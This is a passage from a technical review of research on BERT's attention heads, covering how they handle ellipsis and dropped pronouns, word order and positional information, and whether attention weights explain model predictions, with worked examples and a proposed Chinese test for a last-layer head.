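Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the final vector of token *t*, *h*<sub>mask</sub> is the mask's final vector, and the matrices *W* and vectors *b* are learned. The method picks the token with the highest score as the antecedent. Like an attention score, this score is a dot product of two transformed vectors, so the method in effect adds a head with a row for the gap. To train it, Konno and colleagues used 17.3 million passages from Japanese Wikipedia in which a noun phrase occurred more than once. They masked one occurrence and had the model find another. Both the training and the query improved results on dropped expressions.

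The same trick could help examine the heads of pretrained BERT, which was trained with masks throughout. One could put a mask where the subject is missing and read the mask's row in a head's attention matrix. But the mask would indicate that a word is missing and where, which the model has to infer in an ordinary dialogue.

### Three heads in one conversation

Yang and colleagues built a system that restores dropped pronouns in Chinese conversations, and they are among the few to have published attention weights for omission. The system is a transformer trained from scratch, not a BERT. It reads each line together with the five lines before it and the two after it. Its final component, a conditional random field, chooses pronouns that fit together across neighbouring lines.

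On text messages, the system reached an F-score of 49.8, compared with 48.2 without its final component and 46.4 for an earlier system with a single attention mechanism. These are modest scores for choosing among 16 types of pronoun and "none", but the ranking was the same on telephone conversations and on questions and answers from a website.

Yang and colleagues illustrate what three of the heads contribute with a conversation about a stock, where the last line omits "it". They say one head links "stock" with "it" and a second makes another link involving "it". The third, they think, collects noise that helps training. They conclude that different heads capture different relations.

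The evidence comes from one conversation, with no score for any head and no comparison with simpler rules. A rule based on position would be an important comparison, since 79.6% of the dropped pronouns in the paper's data were subjects at the start of a line. A head that always attends from the first word of a line to a noun in an earlier line would often appear to find the antecedent.

The system may also restore the wrong pronoun even when the link is correct. In the grandfather example, it restored "they" instead of "he". Yang and colleagues say that the system had identified the right referent but then chose the wrong pronoun for it.

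### Shapley head values

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) measures how much each of BERT's own heads helps the model recognise grammatical sentences, regardless of the head's attention weights. Each head has a gate that is either 1 or 0, and at 0 the head contributes nothing to the output.

Switching off one head at a time can give a misleading picture, because what a head contributes depends on which others are active. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a reward fairly among players, averages over the possible orders in which heads could be switched on:

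$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{A \in Q} \left[ V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A) \right]$$

For each order in *Q*, *A* is the set of heads already switched on when head *h* is added, and *V* is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model has two heads and is right 50% of the time with neither, 60% with only the first, 70% with only the second and 90% with both. The first head adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added last, so its value is the average, 15. The second adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the whole gain of 40 points. Removing each head separately from the complete model would lower accuracy by 20 and 30 points, which add up to 50, more than the whole gain.

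BERT-base has 2<sup>144</sup> combinations of heads, about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>, so Fekete and Bjerva estimated the values from random samples. They stopped sampling a head when they could tell with 90% confidence whether it helped or harmed, so the sign of a value is more reliable than its size.

The sentences came from BLiMP, a test set with 67 groups of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. Fekete and Bjerva added small modules to BERT and trained a classifier to pick the acceptable sentence. They argue that these modules bring out BERT's existing knowledge without reshaping it. They did the same for RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained on ten times as much text.

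Two of the 67 groups cover ellipsis, and both concern noun phrases. In the first, one acceptable sentence is "This print scares a lot of busy senators and Benjamin scares a few". The unacceptable version moves "busy" to the end, giving "scares a few busy". In the second group, the unacceptable sentence leaves out the noun, while the acceptable one repeats it, as in "some big shirt", and so contains no ellipsis.

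Each group yields a list of 144 Shapley values, and Fekete and Bjerva sorted these lists into ten clusters by similarity. BERT's two ellipsis groups ended up in different clusters, although they should have shared one if BERT had a set of heads for ellipsis. One was in a cluster made up mainly of filler-gap sentences, in which a word such as "what" fills a gap later in the sentence ("Brett knew what many waiters find"). The other was in a mixed cluster of 25 groups from nine areas of grammar. In RoBERTa, the two ellipsis groups shared a cluster, but it also contained irregular verb forms and other unrelated material.

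Fekete and Bjerva suggest that ellipsis resembles filler-gap sentences because both link a gap to material elsewhere. That is plausible, but it rests on a single cluster, and BERT's clusters were not very stable. When Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering, agreement with the published clusters averaged 0.50 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.28 for random clusters.

Fekete and Bjerva then switched off the ten most helpful heads for one group and measured the loss of accuracy on the others. In the filler-gap cluster, accuracy fell significantly more for members than for non-members (*p* ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> after a Bonferroni correction). So BERT seems to rely on some of the same heads throughout that cluster, but the test gives no separate result for the ellipsis group. The comparison left out the mixed cluster, which contains the other ellipsis group. The researchers also caution that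 setting a head's output to zero puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which may itself cause some of the loss.

A larger problem is that BLiMP's unacceptable ellipsis sentences end in an adjective without a noun, so a model can reject them without identifying the missing noun. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) make a similar point in *The Grammar of Transformers*, their review of 337 articles on grammar in language models. Several models match or outperform people on these sentences, but the sentences cover only specific cases of noun phrase ellipsis, and the errors may be comparatively easy to detect. The sentences don't include dropped pronouns or missing verb phrases, which are much closer to what happens in dialogue.

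Even a perfect result on these sentences would therefore reveal little about how BERT recovers missing words. Shapley values also don't show where a head attends, so they can't confirm that a head in the last layer points from a gap to its antecedent.

### Finding the words and finding the gap

Cao and colleagues argue that dialogue-rewriting systems should treat coreference and ellipsis differently. Resolving a pronoun usually means replacing it with one continuous phrase. Resolving an ellipsis may require inserting several phrases, taken from different parts of the dialogue, at the same place.

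In one example, someone asks who has the highest martial arts skill in the novel *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*. The answer is Duan Yu, and the first speaker then asks "Why?". The complete question, "Why is Duan Yu's martial arts the highest in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*?", adds four pieces after the Chinese word for "why": the novel, the name, the particle 的 ("of") and the skill. RUN, the system with the editing grid, chose the right pieces but put them in the wrong order. A head would have the same problem, since its weights on the four pieces don't specify an order. It would also have to give weight to 的, which has hardly any meaning of its own.

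Cao and colleagues split the task into two steps. First, a model lists the edits, such as replacing "he" with "Ben Affleck" and inserting "as Batman". The list includes the words to insert but not their positions. The second step produces the complete line from the dialogue and the list. The table compares three versions on REWRITE, where F1 again measures single restored words and F3 measures triples.

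| Version | F1 | F3 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted edits, insertions at random positions | 85.6 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Predicted edits, second model writes the line | 91.0 | 82.1 | 73.5 |
| Correct edits, second model writes the line | 98.1 | 91.2 | 86.3 |

With random positions, the system still restores most of the right words, but only a third of its lines are correct. Even with a perfect list of edits, about 14% of the lines differ from the annotators' version. Finding the omitted words and finding where they go are evidently separate problems, and insertions account for 79.3% of the full system's errors on REWRITE. The omission pairs of Zhang and colleagues test both at once, because a head's score counts only the weight between the right word and the right position.

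Cao and colleagues also report that only 0.15% of the edits in RESTORATION-200K are replacements. Zhang and colleagues used that dataset to compare BERT's layers, and found that layer 12 was better than layer 6 at placing words but not at finding them. That advantage therefore concerns omission almost entirely.

### Tests of ellipsis in language models

Fine-tuned BERT can find the antecedents of some kinds of ellipsis well. In *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2019) treated the sentence with the gap as a question and had the model mark the answer in the surrounding text. BERT scored 86.0 for sluicing and 78.7 for verb phrase ellipsis, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 70.0 and 72.9 for the best earlier systems. Adding training data on coreference raised the score for verb phrase ellipsis by up to 2.9 points, which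 suggests that the two tasks draw on some of the same abilities. The method can mark only one continuous stretch of text, so it fails when the antecedent is split or only implied.

*Ellipsis-Dependent Reasoning* (Hardt, 2023) set a later, harder test. It paired elliptical examples with versions that spelled everything out, and used questions that could only be answered by resolving the ellipsis. The best models of the time did well on the full versions but struggled with all except the simplest elliptical ones. Comparing the two versions separates trouble with ellipsis from trouble with the content. Adding a subject to 吃了 would allow a similar comparison for a single head.

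Testa, Chersoni and Lenci (2023) found in *We Understand Elliptical Sentences, and Language Models Should Too* that models prefer elliptical sentences that describe typical events but are poor at naming the missing verb. A preference for typical events can therefore look like an understanding of ellipsis. Similarly, a head that links verbs to likely subjects can appear to fill in a missing word.

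More recent models have much less trouble recovering the missing words. Zhang and Bos (2025), in *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, tested seven models on 120 English texts, most of them with verb phrase ellipsis. The models had to translate each text into a formal graph of its meaning, with the omitted material written out. Gemma2-9B did best on ordinary sentences, with a score of 96.3, but scored 78.1 on the elliptical texts. After training on 600 additional examples of ellipsis, Gemma2-9B reached 89.2 on the elliptical texts and Ministral-8B reached 90.6.

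Zhang and Bos conclude that the models are good at resolving ellipsis. When they checked the best model's output, it had failed to copy the missing material in only three of the 120 cases. Most of its errors concerned other parts of the meaning, such as how clauses were related or how negation combined with tense.

The test offered few chances to choose the wrong antecedent, however, because in 81% of the texts only one verb phrase could fill the gap. The other 23 texts had at least two candidates, as in "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't", where either "hope to succeed" or "succeed" could be missing. Even in those texts, picking the most recent verb phrase was usually right. To count as finding the antecedents of verb phrase ellipsis, a head should therefore have to do better than that rule.

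## Word order: where position shows in attention and how much the model depends on it

Zhang and colleagues thought that one head in BERT's last layer helps put missing words in the right place by detecting positions. But word order conveys several kinds of information, and a head could encode one without the others.

In "dog bites man", the absolute position of "man" is third, its distance from "dog" is two words, and its grammatical role is object. Adding "yesterday" at the front changes every absolute position but not the distances or roles. "Dog suddenly bites man" increases the distance between "dog" and "man" but keeps their roles, while "man bites dog" swaps their roles.

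The input doesn't contain the finished line, so no position vector encodes where "eat napkins" should go in it. The head would have to use the phrase's function in the sentence, which is close to grammatical role. Absolute position or distance would be enough only if missing words nearly always went in the same place. They may well do so, since most of the dropped pronouns in Yang and colleagues' data belonged at the start of a line.

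### How a head finds the next word

All of BERT's information about order comes from the position vectors it adds to the tokens at the input. In layer 1, their effect on a head's scores can be written out. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the vector of token *i* without its position, *p<sub>i</sub>* the position vector, and *A* the product of the head's query and key matrices. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of token *j* for token *i* is:

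$$(t_i+p_i)^\top A\,(t_j+p_j) = t_i^\top A\,t_j + t_i^\top A\,p_j + p_i^\top A\,t_j + p_i^\top A\,p_j$$

The first term depends only on the tokens' identities, and the last only on their positions. If the last term dominates, the head attends by position regardless of the words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) separates the two influences for first-layer heads and leaves deeper layers to future work. By layer 12, token and position are no longer separate parts of each vector, so this calculation can't determine what a head there responds to.

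BERT's position vectors encode absolute positions, but heads can use them to find a word at a fixed distance. The original transformer used position vectors made of sine and cosine waves (*Word Order Does Matter*, 2022), whereas BERT learns its own. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) found that training on masked words can produce similar waves, and that attention then concentrates on nearby tokens at particular distances.

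Waves make this possible because, if *p<sub>i</sub>* = (cos *ωi*, sin *ωi*), the dot product of *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>* is cos *ω*(*i* − *j*), which depends only on the distance between the tokens. A head whose matrices rotate *p<sub>i</sub>* forward by one step gives token *j* a score proportional to cos *ω*(*i* + 1 − *j*), which is highest for the next token. If *ω* is 60° and the scores are six times the cosine, the third token in a six-token text gives 0.91 of its attention to the fourth and about 0.05 each to itself and the fifth. This wave repeats every six tokens, so longer texts require several waves of different lengths.

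### Positional heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to the current, previous and next token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, did the same for the next token. None of the nine was in layer 12 or any other layer above 8. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) likewise found BERT-base's positional heads mostly in earlier layers and its syntactic heads in later ones.

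A strongly positional head may also respond to the words themselves. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for exploring attention, examines head 2-0 (in the tool's numbering). In a search that started from the word "of", the head attended to the following word in all 50 matches. Many of the matches also contained a preposition followed by a word such as "his" or "its". The head's output could therefore still carry information about what kind of word came next.

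Heads of this kind would hardly show up in Zhang and colleagues' grid of weights between the context and the last line, because a word and its neighbour are nearly always in the same part of the dialogue. The napkin head has to work across a longer and more variable distance, whatever it detects.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) found that heads in the early layers of pretrained BERT-base attended mostly to tokens before the current one, while most heads in later layers attended more to tokens after it. They averaged attention at each distance over 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens, correcting for the fact that long distances occur less often. German and Arabic models showed the same trend. Pascual and colleagues suggest that BERT, like people, processes language from left to right.

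A less interesting explanation is that heads attend most to [CLS] in earlier layers and to [SEP] and punctuation in deeper ones. [CLS] always comes first, while [SEP] and punctuation come after most words at least as often as before them. Pascual and colleagues do not describe removing these tokens from their averages, so the tokens may account for some of the shift.

A tendency to attend to later words could also raise some of the weights in Zhang and colleagues' grid, because the last line comes after the context. If those weights also fell with distance, the context would attend most to the first words of the last line, where many omitted subjects belong. A head could then seem to detect insertion points when it only attends more to nearby later words.

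### From position to grammatical role

Lin and colleagues tested how far through BERT's layers the token vectors still encode absolute position. For each layer, they trained linear classifiers to identify the *n*th token of a newspaper sentence, for *n* from 2 to 9. Each classifier received one vector at a time, so it could not count tokens and had to rely on position information in the vector itself. In layers 1 to 3 of BERT-base, the classifiers were almost perfect. From layer 4 onwards, their accuracy dropped sharply as *n* increased.

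They then tested for grammatical structure. In one task, the classifier had to find the main auxiliary verb, which in every training sentence was also the first auxiliary, as in "the cat will eat the fish that can swim". In the test sentences, another auxiliary came before the main one, as in "the cat that can meow will sleep". A classifier that had learned to pick the first auxiliary would choose "can". With vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base, the classifiers chose the main auxiliary almost every time.

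Results were more mixed for finding the subject. After training on sentences whose first noun was the subject, the classifiers for BERT-base's later layers correctly chose "bee" in "the queen bee can sting". They did poorly on "the queen's bee can sting", perhaps because "'s" can also be short for "is", which would make the queen the subject. The classifiers for the larger BERT scored below chance even on sentences like "the queen bee can sting", and Lin and colleagues could not explain why.

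Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT replaces information about linear position with information about hierarchical structure. A classifier's failure to recover position doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a more complex classifier might find it. But a head's query and key matrices are linear maps, so information that is hard for a linear classifier to extract is probably hard for a head to use. A head in layer 12 is therefore unlikely to have precise access to absolute position.

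It may have much better access to grammatical role, although role is harder to test because the words alone often reveal it. Anyone who sees "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can guess who did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore tested cases where that guess is wrong. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained a small neural network to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary text. They then swapped the subjects and objects of sentences to produce examples like "The onion chopped the chef".

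In the lower layers, the classifiers mostly predicted the noun's typical role. In the higher layers, they were highly accurate on both the original and the swapped sentences. The two versions contain the same words, so only word order could distinguish them. Tests on naturally occurring sentences with unusual subjects or objects showed that BERT acquires this information gradually over the first half of the network.

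Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the classifiers relied on a rough rule, such as that subjects come early in a sentence. They trained and tested new classifiers on sentences in which they had moved words by up to two places, which keeps early words early but destroys the grammar. For nouns in unusual roles, the new classifiers did no better than chance, so rough position alone was not enough to identify those roles.

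This is the best evidence that BERT represents what word order means. The evidence is about the model's vectors rather than specific heads, but some heads must be involved, since only attention moves information between words. Most of this processing seems to happen well below layer 12. If a head in the last layer sends "eat napkins" to the right place, it may be using roles that lower layers have already computed, in which case "position detection" would be a misleading name for what it does.

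### Shuffled sentences

Many models that can represent word order do not need it for their tasks. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers for both answers, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. The table shows the averages over the three models.

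| Task | Accuracy with all words shuffled (%) | Accuracy with two nouns swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

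On CoLA, the models correctly classified nearly every shuffled sentence as unacceptable. They scored poorly because their answers were compared with the original labels, half of which were "acceptable". On the other five tasks, most answers stayed the same after shuffling. For example, one model correctly classified a passage about the Apollo programme as answering a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It gave the same answer, with 99% confidence, when the question was how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

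For film reviews, single words explain much of this. Pham and colleagues estimated each word's importance by masking words at random and recording how the model's confidence changed. For each review that a model classified correctly under five different shuffles, they looked up the most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When that word was positive (such as "thrilling"), the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word is enough to classify at least 60% of the examples.

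In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for QNLI, Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads that linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of position. Three of these heads, one in each of the first three layers, accounted for 87% of the matching. Setting the weights of all 15 to zero reduced accuracy on 5,000 examples from 100% to 75.5%, while doing the same to 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. The model evidently relied on matching words, which depends little on word order.

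In dialogue rewriting, heads like these could help place insertions without detecting position, by finding the repeated words that Liu and colleagues called "matching anchors".

*How effective is BERT without word ordering?* (Hessel and Schofield, 2021) reports that shuffling the input changes BERT's token vectors and attention surprisingly little. In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) studied a multilingual BERT in English, Swedish and Russian. They built a grammatical tree from each head's attention weights and compared its accuracy before and after changing the word order. Reversing short phrases ("to school" becoming "school to") or moving whole clauses made little difference for most heads, while shuffling all the words made a much larger one.

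Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the position vectors with zeros or random numbers. Their scores changed only slightly, and they conclude that the model barely uses positions to build its trees. However, each score measured the difference between the original and the reordered sentence. Without position vectors, BERT cannot distinguish the two versions, so the difference will be close to zero even if both trees are bad. The result is weak evidence that heads do not need positions.

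*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports that pretraining on shuffled text has little effect on performance after fine-tuning on normal text. Models pretrained without position vectors lost considerably more performance, so the position vectors seem to have been useful even with shuffled text. One possible reason is that shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of a split word in order, so "##less" still follows "flight". *Word Order Does Matter* compares shuffling before and after words are split, and finds that various tasks outside GLUE require word order. For those tasks, fine-tuning often cannot make up for what the model did not learn from shuffled text.

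### Predicting the missing word

BERT depends much more on word order in the task it was pretrained for. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) masked one content word per sentence, rearranged the sentence and had two multilingual models predict the word. They used about 300 sentences in each of five languages. The table gives the results for multilingual BERT and the share of words that changed position in the Chinese sentences.

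| Change to the sentence | Chinese words moved (%) | Correct, Chinese (%) | Correct, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.3 | 21.9 |
| Content words shuffled, others fixed | 27 | 22.3 | 12.3 |
| Words swapped with their grammatical dependents | 48 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| All words shuffled | 95 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

After a full shuffle, the right word was rarely among the model's top five predictions. The Chinese results are the most relevant to dialogue rewriting, although Zhang and colleagues used a different, Chinese-only BERT. Accuracy on Russian fell just as far, from 27.6% to 0.8%, even though Russian marks grammatical roles with word endings and has fairly free word order.

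Feldman and colleagues point out that shuffling also makes a sentence ungrammatical, and their experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of losing word order. They also did not test people on the same sentences. Predicting one exact word from a set of shuffled words is hard for anyone, particularly when the mask's position no longer shows where the word belongs.

The contrast with GLUE comes mainly from what the tasks require. A review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive in any order, but the masked word in "the scientist [MASK] the books" is very likely a verb because of its position. BERT predicts that word from its final vectors, so word order affects the last layer's output. This effect need not arise in the last layer's heads, because any lower layer could have used the positions first.

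### What indifference to order means

A classifier that gives the same answer after shuffling may still contain information about word order, because in many cases the answer should stay the same. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) argue in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different. For example, most readers given the shuffled words of "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" would guess who chased whom.

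To test this, they wrote a program that repeatedly cuts a shuffled sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping a new order whenever the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. Shuffling the input reduced accuracy on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent when the program first restored a likely order. GLUE therefore has few examples in which word order decides the answer, so a model could represent order very well without scoring higher.

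Pham and colleagues tested this directly by training RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two random words had been swapped. It was right about 95% of the time on new sentences. When they fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks, its answers were one and a half to two times as sensitive to shuffling as before. Accuracy on normal sentences hardly changed; the largest average gain was one percentage point. The same pretrained model can therefore respond to word order or mostly ignore it, depending on what the training rewards.

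Conversely, Papadimitriou and colleagues could read grammatical roles from BERT's vectors, but a fine-tuned classifier doesn't necessarily use them, as the answer about Apollo and Phillips shows. A model's sensitivity to order also doesn't show which layer is responsible. Jo and Myaeng's classifiers detected swapped neighbouring words best from heads in the upper layers, which makes some sensitivity in layer 12 plausible. But detecting that something is out of order is a different ability from identifying where a missing phrase belongs.

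### A test for the last-layer head

Chinese makes it easy to keep the words and move the insertion point, as a test of position detection requires. Suppose the first speaker says 新老师来了 ("The new teacher is here"). The second speaker then asks one of two questions made up of the same five characters:

| Last line | Meaning | Where "the new teacher" belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 安娜认识吗 | Does Anna know the new teacher? | before 吗 (question particle) |
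| 认识安娜吗 | Does the new teacher know Anna? | before 认识 ("know") |

If a head tracks the insertion point, its strongest link from "the new teacher" should move from 吗 to 认识. Simpler habits predict other patterns:

| What the head follows | Strongest link, first question | Strongest link, second question |
|---|---|---|
| The insertion point | 吗 | 认识 |
| The first word of the line | 安娜 | 认识 |
| The last word of the line | 吗 | 吗 |
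| The verb | 认识 | 认识 |
| The name | 安娜 | 安娜 |

Either question alone would leave at least two explanations open, but both together leave only one. A useful score is the weight on 吗 minus the weight on 认识 in the first question, minus the same difference in the second. If the weights are 0.12 and 0.05 in the first question and 0.04 and 0.15 in the second, the score is 0.07 − (−0.11) = 0.18. A head that gives the verb more weight by the same amount in both questions scores zero.

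The experiment would need several hundred such pairs, with different verbs and names. Native speakers would need to confirm that each question has the intended reading, since 认识安娜吗, for example, could also mean "Do you know Anna?" The experiment would also need complete questions for comparison, such as 安娜认识本吗 ("Does Anna know Ben?") and 本认识安娜吗 ("Does Ben know Anna?"). Nothing is missing from these, so a head that shows the same change here is responding to word order and not to an omission. Adding 20 to every position number would test for absolute position, because it leaves all distances and roles unchanged.

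Researchers should test all twelve heads before and after fine-tuning, and correct for picking the best one. A head that passes in the pretrained model would support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, although it might be using grammatical roles already encoded in its input instead of computing positions itself. If heads pass only after fine-tuning, the ability came from training on rewritten dialogue. If none passes, the high weights on "eat napkins" probably reflect related meanings or a tendency to attend to a particular part of the line.

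## Whether the model uses what its heads show

A head can reliably link pronouns to their antecedents and still have no effect on what the model predicts. A large attention weight may multiply a vector so short that the head passes on almost nothing. Other heads may supply the same information, or the task may not require it.

### From weight to contribution

This example again uses the row for "she" in "Ann says she won", but with another invented head. Each transformed vector has two numbers, and the remaining tokens get negligible weight.

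| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.60 | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.06, 0.00) | 0.06 |
| won | 0.30 | (0.0, 2.0) | (0.00, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| [SEP] | 0.10 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 |

The head's output is the sum of the products, (0.07, 0.61). This row would count as a success in a hit rate, because "she" attends most to "Ann". But removing the contribution of "Ann" would only change the output to (0.01, 0.61), while removing the contribution of "won" would shrink it to (0.07, 0.01).

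Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much these lengths vary in BERT-base. In an average head, their standard deviation was 22% of their mean, so the weight is usually a fair guide to the contribution. In head 2-4, though, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so the two don't cancel out as they do for [SEP].

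Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas frequency had almost no relation to the weights. Pronouns are among the most frequent words, so a given weight on "she" probably contributes less than the same weight on "daughter". Averages of raw weights miss this difference. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the products also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

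Even a long product shows only that the head changes a token's vector. Whether that change affects the prediction depends on all the computation that follows.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Their main experiments used a simpler network than BERT. This simpler network processes the text in both directions, produces one vector per word, and averages these vectors using a single set of attention weights. A final layer turns the average into a prediction.

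Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, removing a heavily weighted word should change the prediction more than removing others. They ranked words by weight and by the effect of removing them, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was about 0.30 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

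An importance measure based on gradients gave a similar result for the reviews, 0.37. The figure rose to about 0.65 in a network that encodes each word separately, probably because the vectors in the first network already contain information from neighbouring words, so a weight on one position isn't a weight on one word. The same problem affects layer 12 of BERT, because the eleven layers before it have already combined information from different words.

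Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive verdict and attended strongly to "waste". They found a very different set of weights, emphasizing "was", that produced the same probability. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the verdict, so highlighting either word is misleading.

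In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second experiment. A component trained with the rest of the model computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced its output separately for each text. Reviews in their data average 179 words, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into one verdict. An alternative set of weights shows that the original weights are not the only possible explanation, but they may still be one.

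Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same network with equal weights on all words. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks.

They then trained complete models to make nearly the same predictions as the original with different weights. To test whether these weights were as informative as the original ones, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

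| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks but just as good on the anemia records, which supports Jain and Wallace's view for that task.

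The dispute also depends on the type of task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with alternative weights for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The method did not produce clearly different weights on those tasks, and the paper used it only for classification. Weights may be easiest to replace when the output is a single yes or no.

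The experiments give reason for caution about BERT but do not settle whether it uses what its heads show. In the 2019 classifiers, every word reaches the output through one weighted average, whereas in BERT, information can bypass a head through the other eleven heads in its layer or through the step that adds each token's old vector to its new one. Changing one head's weights could therefore leave the prediction unchanged even if the head normally contributes to it. The experiments also concern the importance of single words, but a head could correctly link "she" to "Ann" whether or not either word matters for the task.

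In the rewriting system of Zhang and colleagues, different weights always change the U-Net's input, although the U-Net may still produce the same edits.

### Removing heads

A more direct test is to remove heads and measure how much worse the model performs. Voita and colleagues did this with the 48 heads that process the source sentence in an English-to-Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. With only ten of these heads left, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by 0.15 points from about 29.6. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to keep the score within 0.25 points of the original.

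Heads with a recognisable role tended to be removed last. There were three such roles: attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation, and picking out the rarest words in the sentence. A model with only 17 heads left still had heads in all three roles. This is some of the best evidence that roles found by matching weights to labels can matter to a model, though coreference was not among the roles tested.

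However, training continued during the pruning, so heads could change roles. When few heads were left, some positional heads also started to follow grammatical relations. A surviving head may therefore have taken over a role it didn't have in the original model. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their system did nearly as well with six heads as with twelve.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did not retrain it. They ranked the heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would affect the model's error. They could remove up to 40% of the 144 heads without a noticeable drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed more.

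They also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In layer 12, this lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. The largest loss was 0.96 points, in layer 9, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For this task, eleven of the twelve heads in the last layer can be removed with little effect on accuracy, as long as the other layers are intact.

Those heads may still encode information. As in other classification tasks, only their [CLS] rows can affect the answer, so a head in layer 12 could link every pronoun to its antecedent and still be removed without changing the answer. The result is also specific to this model. When Michel and colleagues left only one head in a translation model's last decoder layer for attending to the source sentence, BLEU fell by more than 13 points.

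Removing heads one by one can also miss redundancy, the problem that Shapley values address.

### Replacing attention with its average

Removing a head takes away two things at once: its habits, such as attending to the next word, and its responses to a particular text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, separated the two. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over many texts and used the average for every input:

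$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>* is the matrix of head *h* for text *i*, and *D* is the collection of texts. With the averaged matrix, the ninth token gives the same weight to the second token in every text. The head can still attend to neighbours or to [SEP], but it can't make coreference links that depend on the text, such as linking "she" to the second word in one text and the fifth in another.

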